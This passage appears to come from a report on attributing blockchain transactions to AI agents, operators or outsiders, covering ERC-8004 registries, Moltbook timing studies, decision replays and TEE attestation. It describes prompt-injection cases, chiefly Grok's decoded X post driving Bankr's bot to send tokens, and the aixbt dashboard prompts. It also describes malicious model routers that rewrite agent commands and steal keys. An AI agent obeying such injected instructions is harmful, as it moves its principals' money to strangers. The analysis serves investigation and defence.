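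Platforms that register agents for other people explain part of the concentration. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. The platform Olas kept 605 entries in a contract and linked each to a separate service. Xiong and colleagues note that such a platform does not necessarily operate the agents it registers. An analyst who counted only the first recipient of each entry would credit Nookplot with thousands of agents that may have other operators. Counting current owners instead would give 6,909 separate holders, but would not show whether Nookplot had also created their wallets.

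Many entries probably have no working agent behind them. In Liu's sample of 10,000, 2,144 entries had a link to a file, and only 72 of those links led to usable data. Xiong and colleagues report in their abstract that 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base have a "live" service, but they required only a valid file that declared a service. Those percentages amount to roughly 12,000 entries across the three chains. The number of working services is probably smaller, judging by how many x402 sellers failed to respond properly.

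*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study of the register, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which similarly found many registrations but little evidence that more than a small subset of the agents were operating.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

ERC-8004 also lets people and agents publish ratings. A long list of reviewers doesn't prove that many independent parties have dealt with an agent. The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can fund a new wallet and rate the agent from there. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027.

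Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first money back through earlier funders and grouped reviewers who shared an original source. This method flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the chain. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none. The largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which suggests that a program wrote the reviews.

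The exact percentages are uncertain. The method excludes funders that are contracts, but an exchange usually pays withdrawals from an ordinary account. Unless the analyst also excludes exchanges, two strangers who withdrew from the same one will look coordinated. Tracing the money back through several funders makes this more likely. The BNB Smart Chain sample is also small, and its 59.2% represents only 45 of 76 reviewer addresses.

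A separate check also suggests that few reviews came from customers. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had sent a USDC payment of the type that x402 uses. The rest could not have paid any agent in USDC through x402 from the address they used to review, but they may have paid another way or used a free service.

Automated reviews can be honest. Liu found that one address had written 645 of the 980 ratings in his sample, nearly all about whether an agent was online and trustworthy. He describes such reviewers as automated monitors. A monitoring company that checks 576 agents may be useful to their customers, but all its ratings come from one reviewer.

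### Owner, payment wallet and operator

An agent's operator may have no address in the agent's ERC-8004 entry, even when the entry contains two addresses that seem to identify the operator: the token owner's address and the payment wallet, which is supposed to receive the agent's earnings.

For example, a platform might register an agent and transfer the token to a customer. The customer names its company's treasury as the payment wallet and hires a contractor to write the agent's instructions and run it on the contractor's server. The register lists the customer and the treasury, but an investigator looking for someone who can stop the agent immediately needs to find the contractor, who isn't listed.

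The payment wallet defaults to the owner's address, so a match between the two may only mean that nobody changed the setting. To name a different wallet, the owner has to supply a signature from it. That signature is the most useful evidence in the register because it shows that whoever held the wallet's key at that moment agreed to the link, but it doesn't show that either party runs the agent.

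Selling the token makes the entry less reliable. The contract changes the owner and clears the payment wallet, but it cannot transfer the server, the model account or any private keys. The seller could keep running the agent under the buyer's name.

The contract's terminology can also be misleading. In the token standard, an "operator" is an address that the owner has authorised to manage the token, such as a marketplace's. It need not be connected to the person who runs the agent.

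An agent's earnings may not go to its declared payment wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked up 669 payments that reviewers on Base had cited as proof of a purchase. All but one went to the same address, an escrow contract of the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a customer's money until the work is done and then pays the provider. None of the provider addresses in their data matched a payment wallet in the ERC-8004 register, so an investigator who watched only the declared wallets would have missed all of these earnings.

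Several agents can also share one payment wallet. Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 746 agents that advertised tools for other software to use, and traced them to only 605 different wallets. When agents share a wallet, it is unclear which of them earned a direct payment to it, so Xiong and colleagues attributed a payment only if the wallet belonged to one agent at the time.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, wallet powers and permitted tasks. This would add the missing operator field, but someone would still have to check the operator's name independently.

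### The claim that agents drive 19% of activity

Merchant (2026), in *17,000 AI Agents Hit DeFi Since 2025*, reported a much broader figure from the investment firm DWF Ventures, writing that "AI agents now handle roughly 19% of all on-chain activity". Others have repeated the figure in similar terms.

DWF Labs' *will agents take over defi* estimates "automated and agentic activity" together at over 19%. That category includes ordinary trading bots and scheduled scripts, which people were using on blockchains long before language models could operate a wallet. Reporting the whole 19% as the work of AI agents ignores this other automation, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the total is agentic.

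DWF also defines agents broadly, from chatbots that need close human supervision to programs that form their own strategy from a goal. Merchant acknowledges that most of these agents work as analysts or assistants while people set the goals. Under DWF's definition, a trade that a person chose after asking a chatbot for advice could count as agentic activity.

The supporting evidence does not separate agents from scripts either. DWF calls the 19% unsurprising because bots reportedly generate more than 76% of stablecoin transfer volume, but a fixed script can generate that volume without an AI model. The estimate also does not specify whether "activity" means transactions, value or active wallets. In the x402 data, this choice alone changes the share of fictitious payments from 21% to 54%.

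DWF counted more than 17,000 agents launched since 2025. A month after Merchant's article appeared, the ERC-8004 register had ten times as many entries on three chains, and roughly 12,000 of those entries declared a service. All three numbers could be accurate counts of different things, but none of them gives the number of operators.

The figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how much blockchain activity is automated. To measure AI agents' share, an analyst would have to know which automated wallets get their decisions from a model, and neither payments nor ERC-8004 entries record that.

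## Can behaviour show whether a model or a person chose the action?

Suppose an agent wallet swaps 100 USDC for a new token at 2:05 pm. A language model may have compared ten tokens and picked this one. The operator may have typed "buy 100 USDC of it now" into a chat window. Or a script may buy the token every Monday at 2:05 without using a model. In all three cases the wallet software can build the same instruction and sign it with the same key, so the chain can record the same transaction. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is then 1, so the transaction alone is not evidence for one over another.

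A longer record helps only if models, people and scripts behave differently over many transactions. Most of the research is on timing, because every public action has a timestamp. In practice, more than one of the three can also shape the same trade. An operator can tell a model which sort of token to buy and let it decide the rest, or a model can write a script that then trades for months.

### What regular intervals show

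The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean. If a wallet pays at intervals of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes, the mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Intervals of 5, 90, 12 and 400 minutes have a mean of about 127 and a standard deviation of about 161, so the coefficient is about 1.3.

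A low coefficient of variation in the intervals between actions suggests that a timer starts each action, but it doesn't show what chooses the action. A script that always buys the same token and a model that analyses the market each time can both run every 30 minutes. A model that can choose to do nothing will usually trade less regularly than the script. If it checks the market on a fixed schedule and trades with independent probability *p* at each check, the coefficient for the intervals between its trades is √(1 − *p*).

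| Fully automated behaviour | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Trades at every half-hourly check | 0 |
| Trades at a random three-quarters of checks | 0.50 |
| Trades at a random half of checks | 0.71 |
| Trades at a random quarter of checks | 0.87 |
| Trades at every half-hourly check from 9 am to 5 pm, with the computer off overnight | 2.6 |

Nobody chooses an individual trade in any of these examples, yet the coefficient ranges from perfectly regular to very erratic.

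Irregularity can also come from the agent's software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the timing of web requests from several AI agents. The intervals varied widely for ChatGPT and for AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, while Claude sent requests at short, steady intervals and Gemini at long, steady ones. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier told browser agents apart mainly by their timing. Random delays confused a classifier that had never seen them, but had much less effect after the researchers retrained it. A website that sells to agents could use such clues to guess which product is visiting. Someone who sees only the payments can make little use of them, because the blockchain doesn't record the pauses between clicks.

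### Timing on Moltbook

The closest tests of timing come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers. A scheduler called the heartbeat activates the agent, which reads the site and may then post or comment.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent running on its scheduled heartbeat should post at even intervals, and that prompts from a person would make the intervals irregular. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts for each agent with at least five posts. Of these 9,838 agents, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a coefficient below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1.0). The other 29.9% fell between the thresholds. Another 46,094 agents had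 posted too rarely to classify, so the human-influenced group is fewer than one in ten of all the agents in the data.

By the formula above, an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. Li's account of the heartbeat is also doubtful. Li gives a minimum of four hours between checks, which allows about six a day, but the agents in the autonomous class made a median of 11.3 posts a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check every 30 minutes. Both intervals may be right for different dates, since the same paper reports that the platform changed its instructions to agents six times in 40 days.

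A high coefficient is no better as evidence of a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active at the end of their study, and 99 had coefficients well above 0.7. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for anyone to do by hand. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient. These results are only loosely comparable with Li's, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li used only posts.

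Li's main evidence that the method works comes from a shutdown of Moltbook. After a security breach, the site went offline and reset every agent's login token, so people had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction came back first.

This check has several problems. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the dates and times in the paper span about 68 hours. The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% that Li reports for irregular agents elsewhere. Another passage reverses the order, saying that heartbeat agents resumed before people re-engaged. Neither order would prove much, because a scheduled agent also needed somebody to reconnect it.

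The shutdown could also have caused some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours, except for a 68-hour gap while the site was down. Over 20 normal intervals and that gap, its coefficient would be about 1.9, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li's calculation, as described, removes intervals shorter than one second but not the shutdown. When Li looked only at short periods after the restart, 39% to 48% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks.

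Li's best-known conclusion is that none of six viral phenomena, which included claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could classify the originator's timing for four of the six, and found three irregular and one mixed. But only about 15% of agents fell into the autonomous class, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

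People may still have written much of the viral material. Li cites an investigation by 404 Media, a technology news site, which found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of the site, acknowledges that nobody on the project verified that all the accounts were non-human. The timing data cannot show whether people wrote the posts, because Li had no posts whose true author was known. Timing also showed no association with the content of the posts or the profiles of the agents' owners. Li takes this to mean that the three measure different sides of human influence, but the same result would also be expected if timing did not measure human influence at all.

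Li's two classes also leave out the people who write standing instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until the platform made it a step in the checklist that agents follow at each heartbeat. After that checklist was redesigned in March, daily posts halved. Whoever edited it had changed the behaviour of thousands of agents that no one had prompted individually.

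### Signs of coordination

Behaviour is better evidence that several accounts share a controller. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked for coordination among 27,270 Moltbook agents and found at least one sign of it in 3,734, or 13.7%. They used four signs:

- identical posts or comments under different names
- activity in the same ten-minute periods
- names that differ only by a number
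- replies to the agent's own posts

The 13.7% is a loose figure, because an agent needed only one sign to be counted. Only 20 agents showed three or more signs, and 1,183 replied to themselves, which isn't coordinating with anybody. Some individual cases are much stronger evidence. For example, the same message for minting a token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, which is unlikely to happen among strangers unless they were following the same public instructions.

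Li found a similar case in four accounts that wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The short gap suggests a common script, but the comments were more varied than other accounts' comments, which Li counts as evidence against a single operator. Even if one person ran all four accounts, the gaps don't show whether that person or a model wrote the comments.

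Wallet records mostly lack names and text, leaving only times and amounts. Matching payment times are weak evidence because unrelated wallets can share a default schedule. If two unrelated wallets each pay every 30 minutes, there is a one-in-three chance that they always pay in the same ten-minute periods.

Moltbook could help measure how often such matches are wrong, because its agents are publicly linked to their owners' X accounts. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports one X account linked to 2,328 agents, while the next largest had four. Researchers could check what share of the pairs of agents with matching times have the same owner. They could extend the check to payments, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook content, 3,529 of them with confirmed transaction histories. They would first have to establish which addresses belonged to the agents that posted them.

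### Daily rhythms and reaction times

Moltbook is busiest during working hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people run most of the agents interactively. Another possible reason is that people turn off their computers at night, which stops any agents running on them.

Ling and colleagues measured the same kind of rhythm in x402 payments. For each payer with at least 50 payments, they fitted a daily wave to the payment rate and divided the wave's amplitude by the average rate. A value of 0 means the payer is equally active at all hours. The median was 0.79 for payers of services that advertise in the x402 catalogue and belong to no known cluster. At that value, the fitted rate ranges from about a fifth of the average to almost twice the average. The median was 0.12 for payers in clusters that pay mostly within themselves, and 0.08 for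 payers whose payments the researchers classed as fictitious.

If an analyst picks one payer of an advertised service and one fictitious payer at random, the first will have the stronger rhythm about 85% of the time. This helps find manufactured payments, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model chose to make them. Someone who asks a research assistant questions all morning causes payments all morning, even if the model chooses every purchase. A script that pays only at 9 am also has a strong rhythm, with a value close to 2, the highest possible. The method would also miss a wallet that serves customers in many time zones, because the customers' rhythms cancel out.

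Speed can rule out a person more convincingly. The median time before a Moltbook post received its first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. People could not have read and answered so many posts that quickly. But the comments shared almost no words with the posts they answered, so a quick reply was not evidence that a model had considered the post either.

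An investigator could check a wallet's history for trades that require both speed and understanding. Suppose an exchange announces it has decided against listing a token. A simple script that searches for the token's name and the word "listing" would buy the token. A person would understand the announcement but need more than two seconds to read it and place an order. If a wallet repeatedly sells within two seconds of such announcements, however the exchange words them, a model is probably involved. The model might only label the news as good or bad, with a fixed rule deciding the trade. A single fast sale is much weaker evidence, because somebody may have known the news in advance.

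### Errors, resemblance and published reasons

An error is informative only if one kind of decision-maker makes it much more often than the others. Truth Terminal's misspelling was hard to interpret for this reason. A better example is a payment to an address that appears nowhere in the agent's inputs and differs from the intended one in its middle characters. Language models sometimes invent part of a long string, whereas people normally copy and paste addresses. But an operator could also make this error by copying the address from a model's answer.

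An agent may also share its owner's tastes and turns of phrase even when the owner isn't making its choices, though investigators who notice the resemblance may suspect the owner. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' X accounts on 43 features, including topics, moral language, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly selected users, and the resemblance persisted among agents whose owners had written no public description for them. Luo and colleagues think the agents pick up these traits from their owners' files and conversations. An agent that buys its owner's favourite tokens may therefore have chosen them without being told to. However, the posts come from Moltbook's first week, when people could post as any agent, so owners may have written some of them.

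An agent's published reasons can match its trades even when a model didn't choose the trades. An operator can choose a trade and then ask a model to justify it, or a model can write commentary on a script's trades. A match is stronger evidence that the model chose the trade if the agent publishes a specific reason and amount beforehand, although an operator can arrange that too.

A mismatch between an agent's explanations and the wallet's trades is often more revealing than a match. If the agent explains why it is buying one token and the wallet buys another, the explanation did not determine the purchase. An investigator would want to count such cases, along with trades that have no explanation and explanations that led to no trade. A selection of well-explained trades from the operator's own website would leave these out.

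### A classifier trained on human judgements

A computer can weigh several habits at once, but it needs examples with known answers. Ling and colleagues had none for the 457,400 x402 payers they could not place in a cluster, so they used human opinion instead. Seven people read summaries of 500 payers' behaviour and labelled each payer organic (serving a real need), non-organic or ambiguous. The majority chose a definite label for 438 payers: 280 non-organic and 158 organic.

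Ling and colleagues trained three kinds of statistical model on these labels, using nine features such as the number of payments, the average amount, the number of recipients and the days of activity. By majority vote, the models flagged 87.82% of the unclustered payers as behaving like manufactured ones.

The labels separate real demand from manufactured demand, regardless of who or what made the decision, so this result does not mean that scripts controlled 87.82% of the payers. For example, the organic group includes a model that buys data for a customer but excludes a person who pays himself by hand to inflate a total.

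Ling and colleagues warn that the labels may be biased. The seven people who labelled the payers saw only summaries of their behaviour, so they may have marked some as manufactured because the behaviour looked automated. Honest agents' behaviour looks automated too, and a model trained on these labels would repeat the mistake. Agreement among the three models does little to rule out this bias, because all three learned from the same labels. Ling and colleagues therefore keep the estimate out of their main results.

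The models' test scores give another reason for caution. Each model caught between 83.6% and 85.0% of the labelled payers that people had marked non-organic. At that rate, the models would flag only about 85% of a population made up entirely of manufactured payers, which is less than the 87.82% reported. The majority vote may be slightly more sensitive than any one model. More probably, the unclustered payers differ from the labelled sample, which deliberately covered the full range from quiet to busy payers. In that case, the sample's error rates would not apply to them.

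### Replaying the decision

Li suggests experiments in which the researchers know which agents people have prompted. For wallets, researchers could fund 300 accounts at one wallet company, with the same budget and token list for each, and randomly assign 100 each to models, people and scripts. Outside analysts would use only the public record to try to identify which group controlled each wallet. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Some of the scripts should copy a model's choices, because an operator could do the same to pass off a script as an agent.

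Such an experiment would show how well a method works in general. To examine a particular agent, a reviewer could replay its decisions. The operator would publish the agent's instructions, name the exact version of the model and its settings, and save everything the model received before each decision. Because language models often give different answers to the same input, the reviewer would give the model each saved input many times and record how often it chose each action.

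Suppose the reviewer replays 200 trades, and the model's most common choice accounts for 70% of the replays on average. If the model made the trades, about 140 of them should match its most common choice, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 13. A total of 110 would suggest that someone or something else chose many of the trades. But an operator might override the model on only five trades, and those could be the only ones that matter. That would lower the expected total by less than four, which the reviewer could not distinguish from chance.

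The reviewer can also replay a single disputed trade. If the model never chooses it in 1,000 replays, the probability that it would do so is very likely below 0.3%, and a person or another program becomes the better explanation. If the model chooses it nearly every time, the reviewer should check what the input contained, because an operator's message saying "buy this token now" would produce the same result. If the purchases stop when the reviewer deletes the message and repeats the test, the operator's message decided the trade, even though the model issued the instruction to the wallet.

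Replays depend on genuine, complete inputs and on access to the same model, which its vendor may have withdrawn. An operator could also rerun the agent until it made the desired choice, then save only that run. Replays would make the choice look plausible because the model did sometimes make it. Attested execution, in which the hardware signs a statement about the code it is running, could make some of these tricks harder.

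A reviewer who doesn't trust the logs can set the agent new problems, such as 50 short puzzles sent at random times of day and night, each with a different number as its answer, and ask it to pay that many cents within five seconds. A person could not keep this up, and a script without a model would fail if the puzzles were varied enough. Passing would show that a model can make payments without a person's help, but the operator could still have chosen last month's trades by hand.

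## Who is behind a transaction when an outsider steers the agent or takes its key?

Even if a replay shows that a message made the agent pay, the message may have come from an outsider rather than the operator, who is the obvious suspect. An outsider is someone with no authority over the wallet. Outsiders can cause a payment in at least four ways, each of which leaves evidence in a different place.

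| What the outsider does | What the chain shows | Record that could reveal the outsider | Who looks responsible without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the agent | A payment signed in the usual way | Whatever the agent read before it paid | The agent, or the operator |
| Enters the operator's control panel | The same | The panel's login records | The operator |
| Changes data between the agent and the model | The same | The vendor's copy of the model's answer, compared with the agent's copy | The model, or the operator |
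| Obtains the key | A valid signature | A payment missing from the agent's log, and access records for the place where the key was stored | The agent and the operator |

### Persuading the agent

A language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a stranger can hide an instruction in something the agent was only supposed to read. This is called prompt injection. A fairly clear case in May 2026 involved two AI systems. Bankr, a trading service on Base, carries out orders written in plain language and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

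On 4 May an attacker posted an encoded message on X. Grok decoded it, and Bankr's bot treated the result as an order. The bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, from Grok's wallet, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), whose summary was also written by software. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that nobody stole a private key and quotes Bankr's 0xDeployer as saying that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not control it.

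Someone who saw only the transfer might have accused xAI of selling the tokens or concluded that Grok had decided to give them away. The attacker's public post pointed to a third party, and investigators could read it without a legal demand.

The cause of a second loss is much less certain. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to reimburse the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the total was unconfirmed and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, some of which may have come from elsewhere.

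Both outlets reported that the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, and credited this explanation to Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist. But in the post, which The Merkle reproduces in Chinese, Yu attributes the explanation to a reply from the @bankrbot account and adds only that the attack seems to have targeted Grok and the bot. Bankr's staff post announcements from @bankrbot, and the bot also uses it to answer people, so a language model may have generated the explanation without any information about what had happened. The Merkle also mentions Morse code, a detail that may come from the 4 May attack.

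The main alternative is that the attacker stole the keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, and Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. That is weak evidence for key theft, because an attacker who manipulates the bot doesn't need to log in either. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This advice fits key theft better, since a new key would not protect anyone from a bot that follows strangers' instructions, but a company that did not yet know the cause might give the same advice as a precaution.

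The persuasion theory also leaves a step unexplained. On 4 May, Bankr acted on Grok's words and moved money from the wallet tied to Grok's own account. To empty 14 other wallets the same way, the attacker would have needed Bankr to accept Grok's words as orders from other customers. Bankr's logs could settle the question, because transfers made with stolen keys would have no matching commands. Without those logs, the 19 May breach is not a confirmed case of prompt injection.

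### Entering the control panel

An outsider who gets into the operator's control panel doesn't have to trick the model. The bot aixbt, which comments on crypto markets, took instructions through a dashboard. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an intruder allegedly entered the dashboard at 2:00 am UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts. The bot then sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published later that day, confirms the date.

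CyberMaterial's *aixbt bot hacked for 106000 in ether theft* recounts that people first suspected someone had manipulated the agent. The bot's maintainer, known as rxbt, denied this and blamed unauthorised access to the dashboard. The Block nevertheless summarised his explanation as "malicious prompting". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the intruder sent prompts through a channel the bot was built to obey.

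In such a case, the agent's log would show what looked like two ordinary instructions from its operator. A replay would confirm that they caused the payment, which would make rxbt look responsible. But the dashboard's login records, preferably a hosting company's copy, could show a session from an unfamiliar device or internet address.

The Block described the loss as apparently "either a scam or an exploit". That caution was reasonable, because the explanation came from the person who would be the main suspect if it were false. The explanation also implies that a person could direct the supposedly autonomous bot's wallet. If an intruder could make the bot send 55 ether by queuing two prompts, anyone who normally used the dashboard probably could have too.

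### Changing data on the way to the agent

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one of several vendors and returns the answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router handles every prompt and answer in readable form. A malicious router can therefore change the model's answer before the agent acts on it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) points out that encrypting the connections does not prevent this, because the user has authorised the router to read the traffic.

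Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, 28 paid and 400 free. Nine inserted malicious code into the commands they returned. Seventeen used cloud-service credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took ether using a planted private key. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, adds that one of the nine inserted no malicious code during the first 50 requests. Another attacked only certain software projects, and only when the agent could act without a person's approval. A short test would miss such routers, so nine is a minimum for this sample. The sample came mostly from a market for cheap, resold access, so the share of malicious routers may be very different among large commercial ones.

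The stolen ether, worth less than $50, was lost through key theft, not through a router altering a payment. The nine malicious routers changed commands and software packages, and the study did not report one that changed a payment's amount or recipient. The researchers did show that the method could work by using their own test router to alter commands for four popular agent programs, none of which checked whether the answer was the one the model had sent. Frances, writing for Coinspeaker, quotes Shou's separate claim on X that a router had drained a client's wallet of $500,000, but nobody has independently verified it.

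If the model answers "pay 5 USDC to seller A" and the router changes this to "pay 500 USDC to B", the agent's log would record the second instruction as the model's own. An investigator would find the change only by comparing that log with the vendor's copy. Vendors could sign each answer so that agents detect changes immediately, but Crosley reports that the researchers knew of no major vendor that did.

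Routers also make vendor accounts less reliable for finding operators. A router typically sends requests through an account from its own pool, so a canary that reaches the model would lead to the router company, which may not know its customer. Some routers buy access from other routers, and the operator may know only the first router in the chain. The account can also belong to someone with no connection to the agent. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, the units of text that vendors bill for. OpenAI's account records would have linked that activity to the researchers.

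An outsider can also change the terms a seller sends an agent. In x402, the facilitator compares the signed payment with the seller's terms, not with what the buyer approved. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on 780 generated payment objects that violated a buyer's instructions. The check accepted 690 of them when the seller had written the terms and 120 when the terms came from the buyer's instructions. These were constructed tests, so they don't show how often real sellers cheat.

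You et al. also describe how an outsider could misuse a permission that the agent signed for an honest seller. A buyer authorises a payment of up to 25 USDC by Friday, and the agent signs a permit naming the seller as the spender. The deadline applies only to submitting the permit, and the allowance it creates has no expiry date. Someone who steals the seller's key a month later can send the buyer's 25 USDC to any address. In this case the chain contains a clue, because it records that the seller's address used the allowance. The usual x402 authorisation avoids the problem by fixing the recipient and the time limit in the signed message.

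### Taking the key

Someone who has an agent's private key can bypass the agent, its model and its control panel. The keys of Owockibot, an AI agent, became public in February 2026. After that, a signature from one of those keys no longer showed that Owockibot had made a payment, because anyone with a copy of the key could produce an equally valid signature.

Several strangers may compete to use the same key. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* describes programs that watch for deposits into Bitcoin wallets with known keys. As soon as money arrives, they submit rival withdrawals and raise the fees they offer until one is accepted. The successful withdrawal has a valid signature, but the wallet's owner had no part in it.

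Agents that keep keys in their own files are especially exposed. GitGuardian's *moltbot personal assistant goes viral and so do your secrets* reports that Moltbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, stores its working files in a folder designed to be backed up as a Git repository. Its documentation tells users to keep the repository private. If a user makes it public by mistake, any key in it becomes public too, and deleting the file later does not remove the key from the repository's history.

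The date a key leaked determines which transactions are in doubt. CoinMarketCap's *Humanity Protocol* describes a case outside AI. Around June 2025, staff at the blockchain project of that name accidentally backed up seven private keys to a developer's computer. An attacker later gained access to the keys through malware and used them on 8 June 2026. The seven keys included three owners' keys for a Safe wallet on Ethereum and three for another on BNB Smart Chain, so an observer would have seen approvals from supposedly separate owners that all came from the attacker.

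This leak doesn't cast doubt on signatures made before June 2025, because the keys were not yet on that computer. It is less certain who made the signatures in the following year, because the attacker may have had access for some of that time. Most of them probably came from the project, since a thief has little reason to make someone else's routine payments for months. After 8 June 2026, a signature alone could not show whether the project or the attacker had made it.

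A leaked key cannot explain a transaction made before the leak. Publishing a key on Friday doesn't show that a stranger could have made a transfer the previous Monday. The operator would need evidence of an earlier leak, such as the code-hosting site's own record of when someone uploaded the key.

Signed messages kept off the chain are more vulnerable than transactions because they can be backdated. Someone who gets the key today can sign a statement and date it last year, but can't insert a transaction into last year's blocks. After a leak, an older signed message is reliable evidence only if there is an independent record of it from the time. An operator could have created that record by publishing the message's hash on the chain before the leak.

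### When an operator claims a hijack

An operator who has taken money from an agent's wallet can blame a hacker, and the transaction may not disprove the claim. An investigator can start by asking which kind of attack the operator alleges, because each kind should leave different records. If the operator says a thief copied the key from the agent's server, but a wallet company held the key and its log shows a normal request from that server, the claim is wrong. The operator could still be an honest victim who misunderstood the attack.

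An operator's conduct after a loss is usually weak evidence that the theft was real. CyberMaterial reports that rxbt moved aixbt to new servers, changed its keys and gave the hacker's addresses to exchanges. A real victim would do these things, but someone faking a theft could easily do the first two. Reporting the addresses is somewhat better evidence because an exchange might freeze the money and identify whoever received it. A public statement from the agent adds little because a stranger may have posted it. The Moltbook breach alone exposed 1.5 million agents' login tokens, according to the security site NHIMG.

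The destination of the money is more informative. As with Lobstar Wilde's transfer, a link between the recipient and the operator would count heavily against the operator's version of events, but the absence of a link would not prove it. Elaborate laundering does not distinguish a thief from a dishonest operator, because both would want to hide the money. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* (2026) traced stolen funds through several blockchains and exchanges, but could not establish whether the thief had exploited a leaked dataset, an old exposure or weak random numbers in early wallet software.

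Evidence from outside the operator's control can be much stronger. OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* recounts that, after the theft from the exchange Bitfinex that year, federal agents found that an online account controlled by Ilya Lichtenstein held the private keys to a wallet containing $3.6 billion in bitcoin. Outside evidence also supported the Ronin Network operator's claim that an attacker had gained access to its systems in the 2022 theft of about $615 million. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) notes that the US Treasury and independent tracing both linked the case to North Korea. Few losses from agent wallets are large enough to attract that much investigation.

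If one attacker empties the wallets of 14 unrelated customers, it is unlikely that any one customer staged the theft. Someone inside the wallet company could still be responsible, since they might have access to all 14. Bankr promised to repay the losses. If it did, the company is less likely to have staged the theft, but an employee acting alone could still have profited. The best evidence of whether one did would be the company's internal access records, preferably examined by someone outside the company.

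## Can hardware or cryptography prove that no person intervened?

An operator who denies choosing a payment can publish logs, but outsiders have to trust whoever kept them. Two technologies can reduce that need. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation produced an output, and it does so without revealing the private data used. Either can tie a wallet to particular code, but a person may still decide what the code does by choosing its inputs.

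### How TEE_HEE locked out its developers

In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project at the Ethereum research company Flashbots, released TEE_HEE, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They wanted to avoid a weakness of Truth Terminal, whose creator could post from the bot's account without followers noticing. Promising to forget the password would not have helped, because nobody can check that a person has forgotten something. TEE_HEE's developers therefore arranged never to learn the final passwords:

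1. **Wallet.** A program inside the TEE generates the Ethereum private key and never sends it out.
2. **Email.** The developers give the program the login for an email account. The program checks that the account has no recovery options, then changes the password to one it generates itself.
3. **X account.** The program logs in to X through a browser, changes that password too, and links the account to the email address from step 2. It removes any phone number and connected apps, and ends all other sessions.
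4. **Attestation.** Immediately after the password change, the hardware signs a statement about which code is running.
5. **Posting.** The program gets an access token from X and posts every 30 minutes.

The wallet was easier to secure than the X account, because whoever generates a private key is the only one who has it. The X account's protection is also weaker, because X's staff can presumably still reset the password or hand the account to someone else, which nobody can do for an ordinary Ethereum account.

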